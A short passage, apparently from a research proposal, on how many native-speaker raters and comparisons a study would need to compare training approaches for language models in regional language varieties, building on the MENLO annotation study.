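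*MENLO* (2025) shows that researchers can collect this kind of rating on a large scale. Native speakers from the relevant regions made 81,014 annotations of 6,423 response pairs in 47 language varieties, rating fluency, tone, and whether the tone and facts suited the region. But the study focused on widely used languages and compared general responses instead of the three kinds of training.

The test would also need more comparisons per language. *MENLO* averaged about 137 pairs per variety, which would give a margin of error of about 8 percentage points on the share of raters who prefer one model. To detect a 55–45 preference reliably, a study would need about 800 independent comparisons. If each rater judged eight pairs, that would take at least 100 people for each pair of models, and more if the same person's judgements tended to agree.

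Outside researchers could recruit the raters and train the pooled and recruited versions with public data. The usage-based version requires deployment data that only a company has, so a full test would need a company's cooperation.
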